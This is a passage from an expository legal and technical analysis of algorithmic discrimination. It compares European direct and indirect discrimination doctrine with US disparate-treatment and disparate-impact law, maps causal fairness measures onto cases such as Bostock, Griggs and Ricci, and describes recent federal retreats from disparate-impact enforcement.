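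The causal details matter more when the employer tries to justify its rule. According to Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, the employer needs a legitimate aim, the algorithm must be a suitable way to achieve it, no less discriminatory method may be available, and the benefits must outweigh the harm. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker expects accurate algorithms to pass this test, because human judgement will rarely predict as well. Kelly-Lyth objects that a model may be accurate only at predicting whom biased managers will promote. An employer should also switch to an equally accurate model with less bias if it can reasonably obtain one. Estimates of how much accuracy a model loses when each path is blocked would be useful evidence on that point.

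In 2020 a court in Bologna, Italy, found that the delivery company Deliveroo had discriminated indirectly because its algorithm lowered riders' rankings for late cancellations whatever the reason, including strikes. According to *Counterfactual fairness*, the company adjusted the rankings for accidents at work and failures of its own platform. The court concluded that ignoring other reasons for absence was a deliberate choice and not a technical limitation.

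### Can an algorithm discriminate directly?

Most European legal scholars have treated algorithmic bias as a problem of indirect discrimination. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue that this is a mistake, because some biased algorithms discriminate directly, which can almost never be justified. They build on two routes to direct discrimination that Lord Phillips described in a 2009 Supreme Court case about admissions to a Jewish school. A decision can rest on an inherently racial ground, however good the motive, or the decision-maker can be motivated by race, even unconsciously.

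Kelly-Lyth illustrates inherent direct discrimination with a recruitment algorithm that scores applicants from a girls' school lower than those from a boys' school. An employer that deducted five points for a girls' school on a paper form would be liable whatever the person filling in the form was thinking, and the same should be true when software makes the deduction. EU directives also state only that there "shall be no" discrimination, so a claimant does not have to identify a prejudiced person.

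The subjective kind is more controversial. Suppose past recruiters favoured men and a model trained on their decisions learns to prefer traits more common among men. Adams-Prassl and colleagues regard this as automated unconscious bias, which is direct discrimination when a manager acts on it. Their argument would cover the earlier example of a bank whose model learned to penalise zip codes from its officers' racial bias, even though race has no direct effect on the model's decisions.

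Some systems work less well for people who are rare in the training data. Lorch and Streitbörger (2026), in *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern*, describe a delivery company that locked a Black driver out of his account because its facial recognition software did not recognize him. Kelly-Lyth finds it artificial to deny that such people lose out because of their race, but concedes that current interpretations of direct discrimination do not seem to cover every case. Lorch and Streitbörger criticize Germany's draft reform of its equality law for not addressing algorithmic discrimination, although such systems were already in use when the draft was published.

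### A test for inherent proxies

Weerts and colleagues turn the case law on inherent discrimination into a two-part test. The model must contain a criterion that is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, and the model must use that criterion to someone's disadvantage. These conditions correspond to a proxy's capacity and use, but the first requires a much stronger link than correlation.

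The Court of Justice has not set out a clear test for when a criterion is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues infer from the cases that the link has to be deterministic, so that a particular claimant would not have met the criterion but for the protected characteristic. In a country that does not allow same-sex marriage, a gay couple could say that they would be married but for their sexual orientation. A credit model that rewards marriage would then discriminate directly against them.

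Two criteria that look harmless can together form a proxy that is inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. A preference for its former pupils is not inextricably linked to sex if many women have since graduated, but it becomes so if the preference is limited to former pupils old enough to have attended only when the school was all boys.

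A pending EU case has the same structure. The Court of Justice's *The combined application of the rule prohibiting visible tattoos* (2026) summarizes a non-binding opinion that Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta delivered in September 2026. The Italian police rejected a woman because of a small flower tattoo on her calf. They exclude anyone whose tattoos are visible in uniform, and women's ceremonial uniform includes a skirt. Ćapeta considers this direct sex discrimination, since a man with the same tattoo could have joined. In a causal graph, sex affects the decision only through the uniform and the visibility of the tattoo.

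A statistical link between a proxy and a protected attribute may not be enough for direct discrimination. In the Adult census data, all 23 people born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would treat this birthplace as a stand-in for race, because 23 people are too few and there is no reason why someone of another race could not be born there. They do expect a court to accept "husband" and "wife" as inextricably linked to sex, because sex is part of what the words mean.

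An auditor can check the second part of the test by changing the proxy in a claimant's file and seeing whether the model's decision changes. British and EU cases suggest that the proxy must have a significant influence on the decision, though it need not be the main cause.

The bank's redlined zip code would not qualify as an inherent proxy for race, because white applicants live there too. Using it could still be subjective direct discrimination if the bank chose it to avoid Black customers.

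### Objections

The boundary is hard to draw under both routes. British judges require an exact match between an inherent proxy and the protected characteristic, but the Court of Justice has not settled how large the overlap must be, for example whether 90% would be enough. An exact match is too strict for real data. In the Adult dataset, three of the 2,331 people listed as wives are recorded as men, presumably by mistake. But if judges relaxed the requirement very far, ordinary correlations would count as direct discrimination, and employers would lose the chance to justify useful criteria.

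When bias is learned, it is hard to tell prejudice from merit. Kelly-Lyth imagines a model that favours slow speech and active verbs because they predict sales. If they predict sales because clients prefer to buy from men, the model may be predicting sex rather than skill. The sales records alone would not show whether clients were responding to sex or skill.

In *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, Campbell and Smith (2022) argue that someone discriminates directly by treating a person badly and regarding her protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. Someone discriminates indirectly, on their account, by acting in a way that disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. Campbell and Smith reject the view that direct discrimination is the intentional kind, and also the view that it depends on whether a rule mentions the protected characteristic.

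This account fits the Bulgarian case well if CHEZ raised the meters because the residents were Roma. It fits the swimming pool case less well, because the council did not regard being male as a reason to charge Mr James. It is therefore a less convincing description of current law than the idea of an inherent proxy. But Campbell and Smith seriously challenge the argument about learned bias. A model does not regard anything as a reason, so on their account a bank that innocently trained one on prejudiced decisions would discriminate only indirectly.

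Classifying learned bias as direct discrimination could also be harsh. In the earlier example, the model left a much smaller gap between Black and white applicants than the bank's officers had. If the remaining gap were direct discrimination, the bank could not defend the model by pointing to this improvement. The result is less harsh if the bank has an alternative, such as training a model on repayments instead of on its officers' decisions.

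An automated test is unlikely to settle these disputes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that EU judges deliberately avoid fixed statistical thresholds and decide what counts as discrimination case by case. Weerts and colleagues likewise offer their test as a way to find warning signs, and caution developers against treating it as proof that a model is lawful.

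### Why the arrow is not the legal line

In each of these cases, the protected characteristic could reach the decision through a mediator, but the legal results differ:

| Case | Path | Could the criterion disadvantage people outside the group? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dekker* | sex → pregnancy → job | No | Direct discrimination |
| *James* | sex → pension age → price | Not among people aged 60 to 64 | Direct discrimination |
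| *Lee v Ashers* | sexual orientation → message → cake | Yes | No direct discrimination |
| *CHEZ* | ethnicity → district → meter | Yes | Direct discrimination if ethnicity was the reason |

Sex can also affect a decision without being a ground for it in law. Weerts and colleagues describe a British case in which a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that if she had not been a woman, there would have been no relationship and she would have kept her job. The tribunal held that she was dismissed because the relationship had broken down, and that her sex was only part of the background.

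An auditor who uses path-specific effects in a European or British case therefore cannot treat every path through a mediator as indirect discrimination. If only members of the protected group can meet the criterion, or if the decision-maker chose it because of the group, the path counts as direct discrimination and the decision-maker cannot rely on the usual justifications. Data can help show who meets a criterion, but a court may need the company's emails, its statements in earlier cases or the decisions it used to train its model to find out why the company chose it.

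## United States law: intent, but-for cause and disparate impact

In the United States, disparate treatment depends on why the decision-maker acted. A criterion that affects only one sex is not automatically sex discrimination, though it can be in Europe. In *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), the Supreme Court let a company leave pregnancy out of its disability insurance, reasoning that the plan separated pregnant women from a group that also included women. Congress reversed the result two years later by adding pregnancy to the definition of sex discrimination in Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. Elisabeth Dekker would probably win in an American court today under that amendment rather than under a general rule about proxies.

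### Changing one thing at a time

Pearl and other causal researchers quote the all-else-equal formula from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*. The court used it to explain why the race of a worker's replacement can't decide a case. An employer that fires a Black worker for lateness and replaces him with another Black worker has still discriminated if it would have forgiven a white worker.

The Supreme Court had applied a similar test in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made women pay 14.84% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The generalization was true, but many women die younger than the average man. Each woman would have paid less if she had been a man, and the Court held that the higher contributions were sex discrimination.

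In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court ruled that firing someone for being gay or transgender is also sex discrimination. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, described a test for but-for causes in which judges change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. If it does, the thing they changed is a but-for cause. Suppose a man and a woman who are both attracted to men work for the same employer, who fires the man for this attraction but keeps the woman. The man's sex is a but-for cause of his dismissal. His sexual orientation is another, but the law requires only that sex be one of the causes.

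The answer depends on what stays the same when the man's sex is changed. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the imagined woman differs from the fired man in both sex and sexual orientation, because she is straight. If the man's sex changes but he stays gay, he becomes a woman attracted to women, whom this employer would also fire.

The disagreement can be stated precisely with a causal graph in which a worker's sex and the sex he is attracted to together determine whether the employer regards him as gay, which determines the dismissal. The majority holds attraction to men fixed and lets the mediator, being regarded as gay, change with sex. The natural direct effect of sex is zero because it is calculated with the mediator held fixed. A but-for cause in American law can therefore work entirely through a mediator, and Zhang and colleagues' definition would classify this effect as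 indirect discrimination at most.

### Criteria that merely correlate

A causal path from a protected attribute through a mediator to a decision does not always establish disparate treatment. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company had fired Walter Biggins at 62, a few weeks before he would have qualified for a pension. Pension rights depended on years of service, which tend to rise with age, so there was a path age → years of service → dismissal. The Supreme Court held that firing someone to avoid paying his pension, though illegal under another statute, is not in itself age discrimination, because an employer can consider years of service while ignoring age.

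The Court added that the case would be different if an employer selected workers by pension status because it assumed they were old. The Justice Department still accepts this rule. *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, applies the rule to lending. Under the opinion, a creditor discriminates intentionally if it chooses a neutral characteristic because it believes the characteristic correlates with race. The opinion also cites courts that treat grey hair as a possible proxy for age and service dogs as one for disability.

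Knowing that an attribute correlates with sex is not enough to establish discriminatory intent. Massachusetts once gave veterans absolute preference for many civil service jobs, when over 98% of the state's veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld the preference in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), holding that the Constitution forbids a policy adopted "because of" its adverse effect on women, but not one adopted "in spite of" it. Veteran status could have served as a strong proxy for sex, but the Court found no evidence that the legislature had used it as one.

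A bank that innocently trains a model on its officers' biased decisions is in a similar position. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the protected characteristic has to be a conscious factor in the creditor's decision, so the learned penalty for a redlined zip code would not be disparate treatment. American courts have not always required the factor to be conscious. In *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), a federal appeals court accepted that a supervisor's unthinking stereotypes could make her ratings of a Black employee discriminatory. A claimant could argue that the bank's model passes on the officers' stereotypes, but the argument is weaker if nobody at the bank still holds them.

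### Where the natural direct effect fits

According to the same opinion, a decision made without considering race would come out the same way if the applicant's race were different. That is true only if the rest of her file stays the same. A Black applicant in a redlined zip code might have lived elsewhere if she were white, and the bank might then have approved her. In the opinion, "but-for cause" therefore means a direct effect. Some limit like this is necessary, because if the test used the total effect, a bank that looked only at income would be liable for treating applicants differently by race whenever race had affected their incomes.

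The natural direct effect fits best in "pattern or practice" cases, in which the government or a group of workers tries to prove that discrimination was an employer's normal way of operating. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted statistics as part of such proof, alongside the experiences of individual workers. At the loan bank, the 11-point direct effect would be relevant evidence because it compares Black applicants with white applicants who have the same zip codes and incomes. The Court also ruled in *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986) that a statistical analysis can be evidence even if it leaves out some relevant variables.

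The average is much less useful to one refused applicant, who normally has to prove that race more likely than not made the difference. Suppose she has a low income and lives in the redlined zip code. The bank approves 10% of Black applicants and 25% of white applicants in her situation. Of every 100 Black applicants like her, it refuses 90, and at most 25 of those would have got the loan if they were white. The chance that race made the difference for her is therefore at most 28%. For a refused Black applicant with a high income in the same zip code, the chance is somewhere between 30% and 100%. Neither applicant can prove her case from the approval rates alone, although the bank's unequal treatment is clear. Each would need other evidence, such as the loan officer's remarks.

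Employment law relaxes the but-for requirement. Under a 1991 amendment, an employer violates Title VII if race or sex was a motivating factor in a decision, even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway. In that case the worker cannot get damages or her job back. The causal path from race or sex to the decision is therefore unlawful, but the main remedies are reserved for cases where that path changed the decision.

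Averages can also hide disparate treatment. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), a company hired men with pre-school children but refused women who had them. Women made up at least three quarters of its hires for the job, so its overall figures showed no bias against them. The Court still held that the company could not have one policy for mothers and another for fathers.

### Griggs and the three steps

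Disparate-impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a power plant in North Carolina. Duke Power had kept its Black employees in the lowest-paid department. When Title VII took effect, the company required anyone who wanted a better job to have a high-school diploma or pass standardized tests, and required both from some new employees. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well.

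The path was race → schooling → diploma → job, and the Court connected the schooling step to North Carolina's segregated schools. But it found the diploma requirement unlawful because the diploma was irrelevant to the work, not because of that history. If the jobs had needed the diploma, the requirement would have been lawful, even though the schools would have been just as unequal.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps of a claim:

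1. The worker proves that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer has to prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by proving that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

These steps determine who decides whether an attribute is a redlining attribute, a question Zhang and colleagues leave to the user. Once a worker has proved the impact, the employer must justify the criterion, as in the skeptic viewpoint of Kilbertus and colleagues. The permitted criteria correspond to Plečko and Bareinboim's business-necessity set, but a court rules on them one practice at a time.

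An employer can't defend a test that has a disparate impact by showing that its overall promotion results were balanced. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 80% of white candidates for promotion passed a written test, compared with 54% of Black candidates. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that Black candidates who had failed the test could still challenge it. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that promoting other Black candidates did nothing for those the test had excluded.

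### What a plaintiff has to prove about causes

In the first step, the cause is the practice and the effect is the disparity between groups. The plaintiff does not have to show what a person's race caused. The interventional question is how the disparity would change if the employer dropped the practice.

This quantity differs from a path-specific effect. If the loan bank stopped penalizing redlined zip codes and changed nothing else, it would approve 46% of Black applicants and 59% of white ones. The gap would fall from 23 points to 13, so the practice causes 10 points of the gap. The effect of race through zip code is 8 points from the Black baseline and 4 from the white one. The practice's contribution is larger because it also includes the bank's harsher penalty for Black residents of the same area. That contribution would stay the same if where applicants lived depended on their parents'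 race rather than their own. Disparate impact can therefore cover spurious gaps, as indirect discrimination does in Britain.

Courts look closely at the link between a practice and a disparity. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), non-white workers held most of the cannery jobs at an Alaskan salmon company, and white workers held most of the better jobs. The Supreme Court held that this difference did not by itself prove disparate impact, because the plaintiffs had to identify the hiring practice that caused it. The justices feared that employers would otherwise use racial quotas to protect themselves. In 1991, Congress relaxed this requirement by letting courts treat a decision process as one practice when its elements cannot be separated. That exception could matter for a model that combines hundreds of inputs.

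The phrase "robust causality" comes from *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Texas agency had approved tax credits for 49.7% of proposed housing units in areas that were less than 10% white, but for 37.4% in areas that were at least 90% white. The Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home sales, rentals and mortgages, permits disparate-impact claims. It also said that a claim must fail unless the plaintiff identifies a policy that causes the disparity. The trial judge dismissed the case the following year because the plaintiffs had not identified such a policy.

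Appeals courts have since disagreed about what the phrase means. In *Inclusive Communities Project v. Lincoln Property* (2019), landlords around Dallas refused tenants who paid with government vouchers, most of whom were Black. The Fifth Circuit rejected the claim because the landlords' policy had not caused Black people to be over-represented among voucher holders. In *Reyes v. Waples Mobile Home Park* (2018), a Virginia landlord required every adult tenant to prove legal residence in the United States. The Fourth Circuit let the claim proceed because the policy was far more likely to exclude Latino tenants than others, even though the landlord was not responsible for anyone's immigration status.

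The Fourth Circuit's reading is easier to reconcile with *Griggs*, where Duke Power had not caused the difference in high-school graduation either. If a defendant were responsible only for disparities it created before applying its own criterion, it would rarely have to justify the criterion, and almost every path through a redlining attribute would be lawful.

### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), an order that makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It requires agencies to give enforcement low priority, review pending cases and existing court settlements, and begin repealing regulations.

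The largest set of repeals concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids racial discrimination by organizations that receive federal money, such as schools, hospitals and transport authorities. The Department of Justice (2025) acted first. On 10 December, it deleted a rule against criteria that have the effect of discriminating, along with provisions on affirmative action. In 2026, the Departments of Commerce (2026), Transportation (2026), Education (2026), and Health and Human Services (HHS) removed disparate-impact liability from their Title VI rules. HR Dive reports the same change at the Department of Labor.

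Even before these repeals, only the agencies could enforce the Title VI disparate-impact rules, because the Supreme Court had ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals could not sue under them. Now a pupil who believes that a neutral discipline policy excludes Black pupils without good reason has no federal Title VI rule to rely on unless there is evidence of intent. HHS and the Department of Justice will still use statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

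Credit regulators have made a similar change. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) now looks only for evidence of disparate treatment when it checks for lending discrimination, according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau states in a rule of 22 April 2026 that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorize disparate-impact liability, according to the law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings. In June the Office of Legal Counsel agreed, because the Act forbids discriminating "on the basis of" race and, unlike Title VII, has no clause about adverse effects. In 2018, when courts deferred to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous laws, the office had advised that the opposite reading was reasonable.

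In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, said it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the FTC promised to continue bringing disparate-treatment cases, including those where a neutral policy hides a discriminatory motive. It also agreed to relax some obligations in earlier settlements that relied on statistical disparities.

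The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to withdraw its part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Since 1978, the guidelines have described how employers can show that a test with a disparate impact is related to the job. They include the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. (The loan bank's ratio is 34 ÷ 57, or 60%.) Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The commission withdrew its affirmative-action guidelines in July, according to Ogletree Deakins, and SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Criminal Background Check Hiring Guidance* (2026) describes a further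 withdrawal in October.

### The argument over disparate impact

Opponents argue that disparate-impact liability causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent. Their main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, outscored other candidates on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results for fear of a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was disparate treatment, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a suit. Justice Antonin Scalia added that disparate-impact law often requires employers to make decisions because of their racial outcomes. The Federal Trade Commission also argues that almost any policy affects groups differently, and that a disparity may reflect conditions outside the institution.

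Supporters reply that people rarely announce a discriminatory motive, and that a needless barrier excludes people just as effectively when no one intended it to. Michael Pillera of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights makes this point in ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump’s Executive Order* argues that the order is wrong about the law. The order is plainly wrong to describe a "near insurmountable" presumption of guilt wherever outcomes differ, because the plaintiffs in *Wards Cove* and the Texas housing case pointed to large disparities and still failed to prove their claims. *Ricci* is better evidence for the opponents, because the fear of a suit was enough to change the city's behaviour.

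The Office of Legal Counsel interprets Title VII's disparate-impact provisions as a way to detect intentional discrimination, rather than treating them as void. It draws on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court restricted part of the Voting Rights Act to cases with a strong inference of intent. Under the Office's interpretation, ordinary requirements are presumed to be job-related, and an employer only has to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. The worker must also prove that an alternative would be equally effective, including in cost. This interpretation moves the law from the skeptic default of Kilbertus and colleagues to something close to their benevolent default.

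The interpretation fits the statute poorly. The opinion's list of presumptively job-related requirements includes high-school graduation, one of the two requirements the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. Congress also stated in the 1991 Act that it was restoring the meaning of "business necessity" from *Griggs* and other cases before *Wards Cove*. The opinion's constitutional objection is more substantial, since the Court has warned that liability for a statistical disparity alone would raise serious constitutional questions.

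### Which paths remain barred

A law remains in force when an agency decides not to enforce it. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that neither an agency nor the president can repeal a statute. Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the Office of Legal Counsel's June opinion does not end private or state-law claims. Home buyers can rely on the Supreme Court's decision about the Fair Housing Act. Age-discrimination law also permits disparate-impact claims, and the opinion expressly does not address that law.

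For the loan bank, the position at the end of 2026 is roughly this:

| What the bank does | Disparate treatment? | Disparate-impact claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Marks applicants down for being Black | Yes | Not needed |
| Avoids a zip code because Black families live there | Yes | Not needed |
| Uses zip codes to predict flood damage | No | Private claim possible for home loans; federal regulators reject it for other credit |
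| Uses a zip code penalty that a model learned from biased officers | Probably not, if nobody chose it because of race | The same as for flood damage |
| Refuses applicants with low incomes | No | Possible for home loans, but usually easy to justify |

A car lender therefore now faces much less legal risk than a mortgage lender when race affects its decisions through zip code, as long as nobody chose the zip codes for their racial make-up. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also protects lenders who follow the CFPB's rules in good faith, even if a court later rejects those rules. ABC News reports that fair housing groups sued the bureau over the new rule in May 2026. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* maintains that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, a question the Supreme Court has never decided.

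Some states have gone in the other direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in employment decisions such as hiring, or to use zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. The zip code provision comes close to writing a redlining attribute into a statute, although it leaves courts to decide whether using a proxy requires intent.

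Colorado's 2021 insurance law covers outside data sources, such as credit records and purchasing habits, and the models that use them. An insurer discriminates unfairly, whether or not it intends to, if the data correlate with a protected characteristic and the resulting disadvantage exceeds a "reasonable correlation" with the insurance practice, including losses and costs. A 2023 draft regulation would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, and to investigate further if the difference in approval rates between racial groups was significant and at least 5 percentage points.

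Like Plečko and Bareinboim's test, the Colorado law limits how much disadvantage a relevant criterion can justify. The law bases that limit on correlation, which is looser than the causal effect used in the test. In the earlier example of a city with both floods and discriminatory dismissals, an insurer of the loans could argue that charging for the whole 6.5-point difference in defaults reflects its real losses, although flooding causes only 4 of those points. The 2025 executive order directs the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws, so Colorado's and Illinois's rules may face challenges.

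### When the proxy favours a minority

Choosing a neutral criterion in order to include Black people may be intentional discrimination if choosing one to exclude them is. The Justice Department adopted this argument in July 2025, in guidance for organizations that receive federal money. The guidance calls neutral criteria "unlawful proxies" when an organization selects them because they correlate with race or sex, or uses them to favour one group intentionally. Its examples include asking job applicants about "lived experience", requiring diversity statements, and recruiting in particular areas or institutions mainly because of their racial make-up. It advises organizations to record their legitimate reasons for using such criteria.

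The guidance defines a proxy by the reason for using it, as *Hazen Paper* does. Under it, a university may lawfully recruit in a poor zip code because the schools there send few pupils to college, but not because most residents are Black, even if it would invite the same pupils in both cases.

Courts have been more tolerant of such policies. For one year, Boston filled 80% of the places at its selective public schools by ranking pupils within each zip code, starting with the poorest zip codes. White and Asian pupils' combined share of places fell from 61% to 49%. The First Circuit upheld the plan in 2023, partly because those pupils still had a larger share of places than of the city's school-age population. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. Justice Alito objected that this reasoning would allow a school to deliberately discriminate against any group that remained over-represented.

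The dispute is partly about the baseline. The First Circuit compared the result with the city's population, while Alito compared it with what the same pupils would have received under the old rule. Alito's comparison better measures what the plan changed, which is the usual question in a causal analysis. It does not settle whether the change was wrongful, because the old rule was not necessarily fair.

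The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel takes Alito's view that a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. Supporters of the Boston plan can cite the *Inclusive Communities* decision, under which housing authorities may use race-neutral tools to promote diversity, and mere awareness of race does not make a plan unlawful. They can also argue that opening a school to neglected areas differs from keeping a group out. The department's position is consistent, but it goes further than the Supreme Court has. It is also hard to reconcile with the third step of a Title VII claim, where an employer benefits from adopting an alternative because it has less impact on a protected group.

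### May a model use race to remove the influence of race?

Several correction methods need to know a person's race, and the law is likely to treat them differently depending on when they use it. Chiappa and Gillam's method uses race at the moment of decision. In the earlier example, it raised a Black applicant's neighbourhood rating from 45 to 55, but would leave a white applicant's rating of 45 unchanged. Two people with identical files could therefore receive different scores because of race, which is disparate treatment under the *Carson* formula.

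In 1991, Congress forbade employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. The ban rules out the group-specific cut-offs that Nilforoshan and colleagues found efficient. It applies whatever the purpose of an adjustment, so an employer could not defend one by proving that it exactly offset an earlier penalty.

Using race only to build the model is easier to defend. The bank in the earlier example, which offsets the effect of a redlined zip code on credit scores, needs data on race to find the right correction, 30 points rather than 38. Everyone in the area then receives the same correction, so nobody's own race affects the result.

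Legal scholars disagree about how far this reasoning goes. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), warn that courts may view many fairness corrections as affirmative action and hold them to its strict standards. Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), replies that removing a bias from a model does not give anyone a preference. She reads *Ricci* as a case about taking away results that people had already earned. The opinion partly supports her, since it allows an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

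Kim's argument is more persuasive when a correction removes a specified influence than when it aims at equal approval rates. The bank that adds 30 points can explain them without mentioning a desired number of Black borrowers. A bank that kept adding points until the approval rates matched would have to mention such a number, and the Office of Legal Counsel would call that racial balancing. Path-specific methods have a legal advantage because they require the bank to say which influence it is removing and how large that influence is.

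Lenders often lack the data to make the distinction. Federal rules require mortgage lenders to record applicants' race but generally forbid other lenders to ask for it. Regulators and auditors have therefore estimated race from surnames and addresses, using the link between zip code and race that makes redlining possible. The FTC now criticizes this method because it has high error rates for minorities. A car lender that doesn't know its customers' race and can't estimate it reliably can't tell whether the right correction is 30 points or 38.
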